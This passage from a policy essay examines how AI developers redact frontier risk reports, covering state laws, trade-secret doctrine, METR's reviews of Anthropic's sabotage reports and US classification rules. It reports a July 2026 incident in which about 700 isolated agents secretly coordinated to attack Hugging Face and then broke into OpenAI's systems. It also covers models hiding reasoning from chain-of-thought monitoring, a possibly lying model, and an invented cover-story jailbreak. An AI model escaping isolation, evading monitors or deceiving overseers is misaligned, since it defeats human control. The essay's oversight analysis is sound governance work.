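| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Character and justification, as far as the ground for redaction permits | Developer, for five years | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Developer, for five years | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
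| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Developer; it keeps audit reports while the model is deployed and for five more years | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For published summaries: effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None to the public for each removal | Developer and AI Office | Under the act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
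| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | California's grounds plus risk-prevention mechanisms | Character and justification, without an exception | Developer, for at least five years, and Under Secretary | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy | Character and justification, without an exception | Developer, outside assessor and Under Secretary; Attorney General on request | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

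Information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to public bodies. Under the federal bill's daily penalty, a developer that left an unlawfully redacted report on its website for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### What a trade secret is

Federal and California law both define a trade secret, roughly, as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can be a formula, a customer list, a manufacturing method or the results of an experiment. Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not require government approval, and usually no official considers whether the information qualifies until there is a lawsuit.

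None of the American redaction rules in the table defines "trade secret." An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act included a definition, but the amended act does not. Developers and regulators therefore have to rely on general trade-secret law, which courts developed mainly to stop employees and competitors from stealing information, not to decide what the public should know about a dangerous product.

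Trade secrecy is the broadest ground for redaction because it does not require anyone to identify a danger. A developer that redacts a passage for public safety should be able to describe an attacker whom the passage would help, or, for cybersecurity, explain how the passage would help someone break into its systems. A trade secrecy claim depends on what competitors know and what they would gain from the passage, and the developer usually has much better evidence about that than its critics do.

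Much of an evaluation report could qualify as a trade secret. A developer's computing budget for its tests, its software tools and its choice of contractor could all show a competitor how to test models more cheaply, even though they might not help an attacker. Trade secrets also have no fixed expiry date, whereas a redaction that hides a flaw in a safeguard is no longer justified once the developer fixes the flaw.

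Under the American rules, a developer may redact a passage if it is a trade secret and redaction is necessary to protect it. The developer does not have to weigh its commercial interest against the public's interest in the finding, even if the finding is important.

### Whether a safety finding can be a trade secret

Some safety findings can be trade secrets. Suppose a developer spends $20 million removing virology papers from its training data, then discovers that the model learns the same dangerous skills from other material. A competitor that read about this finding could avoid the same expensive mistake. American trade-secret law has long recognised that knowing what does not work can be valuable.

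In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that health and safety data on pesticides could be trade secrets and therefore property that the Constitution protects. But it also held that the government could disclose data that a company had submitted after the law gave clear notice that such data could be disclosed. A legislature could probably do the same for AI by requiring developers to publish specified safety results even if they are trade secrets. California, New York and Illinois chose to let developers redact trade secrets.

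A bare conclusion is much harder to defend as a trade secret. Competitors would learn little about building a better model from a sentence in a developer's report such as "the model crossed our threshold for biological risk". Publishing that sentence may still lose the developer customers or attract regulators, so keeping it secret has financial value. But trade-secret law normally protects advantages that others could use for themselves, which doesn't include avoiding bad publicity.

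The case for redaction is stronger for unreleased models, because a high score might reveal to competitors how far ahead the developer is, or which abilities it plans to sell next. That information has commercial value, but not for long. SB 53 requires the transparency report when the developer releases the model, and by then competitors can test the model themselves.

Developers have other reasons to want broad permission to redact trade secrets. A company can restore a redacted passage later but cannot undo a disclosure, so a cautious lawyer will redact when in doubt. Good evaluations are also expensive, and developers would have less reason to pay for new ones if competitors could copy every new test from a published report. Audit reports add to the concern because they describe a company's internal controls in detail. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation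 bill* reports that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the audit and data-sharing requirements proposed in an earlier federal draft, saying they could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk.

Critics can answer that the developer decides what counts as its own trade secret and has the same commercial motive to hide bad results that Volkswagen and Merck had. The trade-secret label can also cover omissions that have nothing to do with danger. If Google had called the human scores missing from its Gemini report trade secrets, outsiders would have had no good way to dispute the claim. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises companies, also warns developers that excessive trade-secret redaction may undermine the purpose of their disclosures.

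A report can often redact methods, the main subject of the developers' arguments, and still publish results, the critics' main concern. In the virology example, the developer could redact how it filtered the papers and still tell readers that this safeguard failed to remove the dangerous skills. Competitors would learn something from that disclosure, but they would not get the experimental details. The word "necessary" in the state laws favours this narrower redaction.

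A score is hard to interpret without its method, as OpenAI's virology results for o3 and o1 showed. If a developer publishes a score but redacts the answer format as a trade secret, readers may be worse off than with no score. The developer should at least disclose whether the format makes the test easier or harder than the usual version, since this reveals little to competitors.

### Confidential filings and other companies' secrets

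SB 53 also requires developers to file some documents that the public never sees. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report certain incidents to the same office. The redaction clause applies only when a developer "publishes" a document, so it gives developers no express right to redact these filings.

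One objection is that this exposes other companies' secrets. Suppose a developer keeps an unreleased model in a cloud provider's data centre, and the provider's contract forbids the developer from describing the building's security system. A full account of how the model might escape its controls could include details of that system. The provider did not choose to make the filing and may not know about it.

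The clause's wording somewhat strengthens the objection, because even in published documents the trade-secret and cybersecurity grounds cover only the developer's own secrets and systems. To protect the cloud provider, a developer would have to rely on public safety, national security or a law that forbids the disclosure. A private contract is not such a law, although trade-secret law may forbid a company from revealing what it learned in confidence.

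The risk seems modest in practice. The developer writes the summary and can usually describe a weakness without naming the provider or explaining how the provider's security works. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to these filings. However, officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" trade-secret risks first, but AGORA's copy of the act does not require them to consult or notify the company whose secret is in the report.

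A notice requirement would deal with much of this problem. Extending the full redaction clause to confidential filings would be a worse solution, because it would let developers withhold from officials the same details they withhold from the public.

### One paragraph, redacted twice

The following paragraph comes from an invented risk report:

> We tested whether Model M would help people without scientific training grow a dangerous bacterium. With safeguards on, testers obtained useful help in 3 of 50 attempts. In all three, they claimed to work in quality control at a brewery. We are retraining the filter and expect to finish in March.

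The developer wants to remove the third sentence, because anyone could copy the brewery story until the filter is ready. Its first draft reads:

> With safeguards on, testers got useful help in 3 of 50 attempts. [Removed for security.] We are retraining the filter and expect to finish in March.

Readers of this version cannot tell what kind of fact is missing. It could be the method, which would mainly interest attackers and the developer's engineers. It could equally be that one tester obtained complete instructions, or that the three successful testers had only an hour's practice, and either of those facts would matter to anyone deciding whether the model should be on sale.

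The second draft removes exactly the same sentence:

> With safeguards on, testers obtained useful help in 3 of 50 attempts. [Redacted: one sentence describing the wording of the three successful requests. It contains no further results. The ground is public safety, because the wording still works and anyone could copy it. We will restore the sentence once we have repaired the filter.] We are retraining the filter and expect to finish in March.

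A reader can now assess the redaction without knowing the brewery story. The reader learns from the note that the missing sentence concerns a method, that it would help even unskilled attackers, and that the developer has a use for the delay. Only someone with the unredacted copy can check this description, so the reader still has to trust that it is accurate. But because the developer has made a specific claim, the Attorney General could cite the note as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the missing sentence turned out to contain a worse test result.

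SB 53 appears to require something like the second draft, because it treats "character" and "justification" as separate items. "Removed for security" doesn't describe the character of the missing sentence, and it barely identifies a ground for removing it, because "security" could mean the developer's cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The exception for explanations that would themselves cause harm doesn't help the developer here. The report already reveals that three attempts succeeded, so "wording of the three successful requests" adds almost nothing an attacker could use. The exception might justify leaving out the word "brewery", or even the fact that the testers used a cover story.

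A shorter note is easier to defend when the kind of information redacted is itself sensitive. Suppose the redacted sentence reveals that a government agency commissioned the test, and a secrecy law forbids the developer from disclosing that. The developer may then be able to lawfully publish only "Redacted to comply with federal law; the sentence contains no test results." This note still rules out readers' main concern, that the redaction hides test results.

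A developer could still argue that a short label counts as a description, since the statute does not specify how detailed a description must be. No regulator appears to have ruled on this. Of the three state redaction clauses, only California's was in force during 2026. New York's act creates an office with rule-making powers, which might set a standard after the act takes effect in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would expressly authorise the Under Secretary to issue standards for justifications.

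## Independent checks on redactions

In the brewery example, readers have to trust the developer's account of what the missing sentence contains, even though a bad result would embarrass the developer. In a redaction review, somebody else reads the unredacted copy, judges whether each redaction is justified and publishes an opinion. The best-documented reviews come from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI.

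### Reading both versions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the planned public version, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

A developer could delete a warning or soften a sentence without marking the change. A reviewer with both the redacted and unredacted versions can find such changes by comparing the full texts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance about the rest of the text.

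The reviewer then judges the removals. METR applied four tests:

- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reason the developer gave in public?
- **Balance:** is the redaction a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** does the missing information bear on anything the reviewer disputes in the report?

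Anthropic had removed technical details about its data filtering and training methods, the differences between successive model generations, and the progress of some internal research. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR accepted both reasons and thought that publishing the details would plausibly help competitors while adding little to transparency.

The materiality test is useful because a redaction can be justified and still remove something that readers need. Anthropic withheld an estimate of how much more computing it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the information should stay out but recommended including a summary. The final report therefore tells readers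 that METR saw the estimate, so they know which part of the argument depends on it even without the number.

Finally, the reviewer publishes an opinion without revealing the redacted content. In the brewery example, a reviewer could write: "We read the missing sentence. It describes how testers worded three requests and contains no results. We agree that it should stay out until the filter is repaired." If the sentence instead revealed that one tester had obtained complete instructions, the reviewer could write that the developer's note was false and that the missing material made the test result considerably worse. Neither opinion would help an attacker. Criticism is harder to write than approval, because explaining precisely why a passage should be public may reveal what it says.

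METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It supported all five redactions overall, but thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. METR did not identify the passage, so readers cannot press Anthropic to release that information.

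Anthropic revised that report after seeing METR's draft criticisms. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommended the earlier one to readers. The later review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Publishing both let readers see what Anthropic had fixed in response to METR's criticisms. In 2025, METR had published only the final review and noted in a footnote that an earlier version had listed six significant issues instead of three.

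### Evidence that never reaches the draft

A reviewer who examines only the redactions will miss whatever the developer left out of the full report. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not judge whether the report should have included the answers. Among the important answers, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

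METR checked less in its next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to doing the work of its researchers, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

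METR could still read the survey questions. The lowest probability employees could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one participant had never directly answered the question. METR called the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

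In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Training can teach a model to hide unwanted reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less useful for detecting danger. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

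In both cases METR found the problem by asking for information that was not in any redacted passage. But it had limited means of checking the answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it could not directly verify the computing estimates. A right to ask questions is probably more useful to a reviewer than a right to read the deleted passages, if someone can check the answers.

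### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports. The July 2026 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) requires a report every three to six months and commits the company to minimising redactions. It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds for redaction, but allows others. Legal compliance includes honouring contracts with third parties, which California's SB 53 does not recognise as a ground.

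Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction and "aim to" give a brief justification, which it expects will often be very high-level. This disclosure requirement is new in the July version, although Anthropic notes that it already disclosed redactions in its previous Risk Report.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A report on a model that could help design a new biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would therefore not require outside review, however much Anthropic redacted.

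Anthropic makes both judgements itself. Its chief executive, its board or the officer in charge of the policy can find that a report is significantly redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company, can also do so. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). This gives someone other than the executives a say in who reads the report.

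The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law forbids disclosure or where sharing would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days and to judge the redactions by METR's four tests. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

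METR's actual terms gave Anthropic more control. In both of its 2026 reviews, METR had to submit its text to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and it aims to limit such checks to confidential information in future. The policy's promise that reviewers are free to publish was presumably already in version 3.0 while METR was working under a veto, since the list of changes since February does not mention it.

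Anthropic did not use the veto. After its checks, METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how training had changed, and removed nothing from the review of the February Risk Report. METR could also disclose throughout that it was doing the reviews, so people would have noticed if one had not been published. A reviewer that knows about a veto may still soften its criticism in advance, and readers would have no way to tell.

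Readers had less outside help with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested an outside review and thinks it should request one next time. The report did include a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which had access to internal documents, code and staff messages, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most outsiders get less access than that, but Anthropic trained Claude and controls it.

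Anthropic withheld from the August report the specific weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says this was to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That is a plausible safety reason, since a future model could learn from the text how to escape monitoring. But a reviewer applying the justification test could point out that it only supports keeping the passage off the web, and that outside experts could still read it in a supervised room. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* values the new reports for increasing transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

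### Who could edit the Hugging Face report

METR's investigation of OpenAI used a different arrangement, in which OpenAI could redact the reviewer's own report. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

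The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. When they noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that this was untrue.

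The terms for publication were stricter. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, and it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

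Where they could, METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe what was missing. For anything else, METR put a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the noted redactions. This is clever because a reviewer can use such a statement to warn readers about a redaction without describing it. But the statement covers only what METR considered important to its own conclusions, and readers with different questions might have wanted other material that was removed. The published terms also do not specify whether OpenAI could have removed an unfavourable statement.

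METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI. In 2025, by contrast, it reported that Anthropic's pre-publication check had not changed its conclusions or tone.

The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

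The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. They needed it because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

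METR also depends on good relationships with developers to do its work, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It disclosed that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because a developer can still withhold access.

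A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also thinks a thorough investigation would require more, including access to every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. In this case, the investigators could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

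A developer can have even more control over a report that covers several companies. While METR was preparing one such report in early 2026, any participating company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company is absent because METR never approached it or because it disliked the draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also discloses that the reviewers noted redactions only when they considered them highly relevant to their conclusions about risk. Even so, METR considered the arrangement an improvement on earlier ones that required it to submit certain reports for a company's approval.

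### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer form of outside scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

An embedded evaluator could see evidence before anyone decides whether to put it in a report. That might have helped with Anthropic's survey, where the misleading statement was visible but the answers behind it were not. An evaluator working at a developer every day can also notice when it stops running an awkward test. But neither company appears to have published a rule that lets embedded evaluators publish findings without permission or formally dispute a redaction. Without such a rule, they may be able to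 tell the public less than METR did, even if they know much more.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Accord, which is voluntary and not legally enforceable, calls for the companies to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. No rule under it appears to entitle an auditor to read unredacted risk reports, publish its findings or challenge a redaction. An auditor could confirm that a company has the internal controls it promised without comparing the redacted and unredacted versions of a report.

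A contract between the developer and the reviewer could settle these points even if no law does. It could list the grounds on which the developer may edit the reviewer's text and require each edit to be visibly marked. The reviewer could be guaranteed the right to publish a sentence such as "We disagree with redaction 4 and consider it important", which doesn't reveal the redacted content. The contract could also fix the period of access in advance, so that the developer cannot end it because of an unwelcome opinion. Anthropic's policy already gives reviewers much of this freedom, and it would be natural to extend it to embedded evaluators.

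### Contractors, regulators and courts

Invited reviewers see the unredacted copy only if the developer provides it, but regulators and courts can obtain it without the developer's consent if the law gives them the power.

| Reviewer | Access to the unredacted copy | Response to a bad redaction | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited evaluator or contractor | With the developer's consent | Publishes its disagreement, if the contract allows | The developer sets the terms and can decline to invite it again |
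| Regulator | By legal right, where one exists | Seeks a correction or a penalty, depending on its powers | May have to keep what it reads secret, and may lack specialists |
| Court | By order, during a lawsuit | Can impose a binding remedy | Slow, and somebody with the right to sue must bring the case |

Invited reviewers tend to have the technical knowledge to recognise when a missing detail matters, and they are quick. METR published its Opus 4.6 review about a month after receiving the report, and the review on automated research took about two months.

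A regulator can insist on answers and compare reports from several companies, but the public may not benefit. The EU's AI Office receives nearly complete reports but must protect the confidential information in them. A regulator can also be independent of developers without being independent of politicians, as the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments showed. Of the American rules discussed earlier, only Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would give officials a procedure for challenging redactions they considered too broad.

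A judge can read a disputed passage in private and hear arguments from both sides, but the side that wants the passage released usually has to argue without having seen it. Lawsuits can also be too slow. If the developer in the brewery example finishes repairing its filter in March, it no longer has a reason to withhold the sentence, and a lawsuit over the redaction would probably still be in its early stages. Courts are better suited to lasting disputes, such as whether a developer may treat a whole class of safety results as trade secrets.

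These checks could be combined. An invited reviewer could read every report and send unresolved disagreements to a regulator, which could take a few important cases to court. The reviewer's contract would have to let the reviewer show the regulator the disputed passages.

### Employees who have read the full report

Employees may know about a bad redaction even when no outsider has seen the unredacted report. Anthropic relies on this to some extent, since its policy requires it to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full version, but most of them may now get a minimally redacted one. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. That is a reasonable security concern, but the change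 also means fewer people can notice a bad redaction.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the officer who runs it. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and to update its board quarterly on the reports it receives. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees presumably still aren't free to reveal trade secrets, so they could say publicly that a redaction is misleading but might not be able to prove it.

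During the 2025 review, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the sabotage report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic would have given the same answer if employees had been afraid to report a problem or had not known about one.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An unnecessary redaction in a document that the act requires could be such a violation, so the employee would not have to show that it endangered anyone. The Attorney General could then investigate the specific passage. The act probably would not protect an outside reviewer who found the same problem under a confidentiality agreement.

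## What governments may classify

Classification is a government's formal decision that information needs protection for reasons of national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* quotes an American statute under which the information must also be clearly marked or otherwise clearly identified as classified. Officials who reveal a classified passage can go to prison, while employees who reveal a redacted passage risk their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit from the developer.

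Redaction changes a single document, while classification applies to the information itself, including in copies, summaries and conversations. An agency that releases part of a classified report redacts the classified passages and may redact others to protect someone's privacy. A developer can also redact passages that no government has seen. Commercial confidentiality protects a company's interests and the company can usually waive it, but only the government can declassify information.

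American agencies also mark some documents "controlled unclassified information". The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes this as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to safeguard, such as personal data or proprietary business information. A developer's private test results in CAISI's files would probably carry this marking. The marking governs how officials store and share a document, but it doesn't determine whether the public can obtain it.

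### The American rules

Congress has left most classification policy to presidents, who have set it by executive order since 1940. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which appears to remain in force. In August 2025, the Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, described the order as still in force. In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still used the order's 25-year deadline for old records.

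An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to make an original classification decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official reasonably expects its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

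Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

Three of the subject categories fit AI evaluations well: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. A fourth, foreign government information, could cover a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI if the two governments agreed to keep it confidential. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, so such a test would be easier to classify than the same test by CAISI alone.

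Few officials have the authority to classify information for the first time. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 delegations of this authority across 19 agencies in the 2024 fiscal year. CAISI's parent department, the Department of Commerce, lists only three officials with this authority in its *Information Security and Classification Management*: the Secretary, the Director for Security, and a deputy under secretary in the bureau that runs export controls. None of these posts is in CAISI, and none of the three officials may classify above Secret. A CAISI tester who believes a finding should be classified must protect it and send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide.

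Many more people can classify derivatively. When they copy or paraphrase a classified fact into a new report, they apply the same marking, or they follow a classification guide that lists which facts are secret. This saves time, but one broad entry in a guide, such as "results of cyber tests on unreleased models: Secret", could classify hundreds of later results without anyone considering whether disclosing each one would cause damage.

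The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. Since "organisation" covers companies, an official could not lawfully classify a poor test result to spare a developer bad publicity. But if the result would also help an attacker, the official may classify it for that reason, and anyone checking the decision has to work out which reason was the real one.

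Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classifying, and they must choose the lower level if they doubt which level to use. But the first rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and it depends on officials noticing and admitting their own doubt.

A classified document must identify the official who classified it, the reason, and the date the secrecy ends. The agency must also mark which portions are classified and at what level, usually paragraph by paragraph. These rules resemble California's requirement that developers give the "character and justification" of each redaction, and both make an exception for explanations that would themselves reveal a secret. Portion marking makes partial release much easier because a reviewer can see which paragraphs the author considered harmless.

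**Declassification dates.** An official who classifies information must choose a date or event that ends the secrecy, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. After 25 years, records of permanent historical value become public automatically unless an exemption applies. Information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

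The 10-year default is much too long for most AI evaluations. A score classified in 2026 would stay secret until 2036, but UK AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview were out of date by May. An event would often be a better end point than a date. For example, an official could classify a software flaw "until the vendor issues a patch", or a test result until the model goes on sale.

In exceptional cases, the head of the agency or a senior official may declassify information early, even if it still meets the conditions for classification, because they decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Nobody can force an official to weigh the two. The American redaction rules for developers don't provide for such weighing when the information is a trade secret.

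### Findings about private models

If a developer discovers on its own that its model can write malware, that finding is not classified, however dangerous it is. The government didn't commission the finding and doesn't own or control it, so it doesn't meet the second condition. The developer can publish it or keep it private, subject to applicable disclosure laws.

Officials have other ways to restrict a private finding. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls can limit what a company shares with foreigners, and a contract may require the company to keep the finding confidential. None of these restrictions makes the finding classified, and each has its own conditions.

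Officials who receive a copy of the developer's finding can probably classify what they add to it, such as an assessment of which military networks the malware would defeat. They may also argue that their own copy is now under government control. It is much harder to argue that giving them a copy also classifies what the company's engineers already knew. The order doesn't spell this out, so a developer would be wise to settle the question in writing before handing anything over.

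The results of a government test of a private model are government information because officials produce them, even if a company owns the model. For example, if CAISI runs a cyber test on a company's model, an authorised official may classify the scores and transcripts in its report, provided they also meet the other conditions for classification.

The fourth condition should be hard to meet for a model on public sale. An outside evaluator can run a similar test and publish the result without seeing anything classified, so the official would need to explain what further damage releasing the government's result would do. Releasing it may expose secret knowledge of the government's own networks or help an adversary work out which of many rumours to believe, but a bare score on a public test rarely does either. Officials have a better argument for classifying results on an unreleased model,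 at least until outsiders can use it.

The order also covers the mosaic effect, where unclassified facts together reveal an association or relationship that they don't reveal separately. Officials may classify the compilation if that association or relationship itself meets the conditions. An official would therefore have to know what the compilation reveals and describe the damage.

**Contributing to a classified test.** A developer's staff normally need security clearances to help with a classified test, and the company may need approval to hold classified material. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* describes the usual route as the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for companies that handle such material. Anything the company produces for the government under contract can be classified.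 If an evaluator such as Scale AI wrote questions for a secret test, it could no longer freely publish them, but questions it had already written for its own business should remain its own.

The boundary between classified and unclassified work is less clear when the same people do both. Suppose a developer builds a tool that helps its model search code for flaws. Cleared employees later use the tool in a classified test and learn that the model can break a particular military system. The company can still publish the tool, but the employees can't reveal the test result, perhaps not even to the colleagues who decide whether to release the model.

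In June, other engineers at the company find the same weakness in the commercial version of that system. If they had no contact with the classified work, the government's claim over their finding is weak. The company would need to prove the separation, which is easiest with dated records and separate teams. A leak wouldn't free the cleared employees to talk, because under the order an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything.

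Classified material could also spread through the developer's ordinary systems. Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, citing a congressional watchdog, reports 815 violations at contractor facilities in fiscal 2025, from more than 4,600 security reviews. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system. The figures cover defence contractors of all kinds, so they don't show how an AI developer would do. But a developer that logs conversations with its models would have to keep classified prompts out of those logs and later training data.

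Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 adds a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes separate nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms for federal testing under the same order. Depending on its wording, a nondisclosure agreement could also bar a company from disclosing unclassified results.

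### The *Progressive* case and nuclear data

Executive Order 13526 leaves nuclear weapons data to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition doesn't require the government to own the data, so, read literally, it covers an idea about bomb design from the moment somebody has it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

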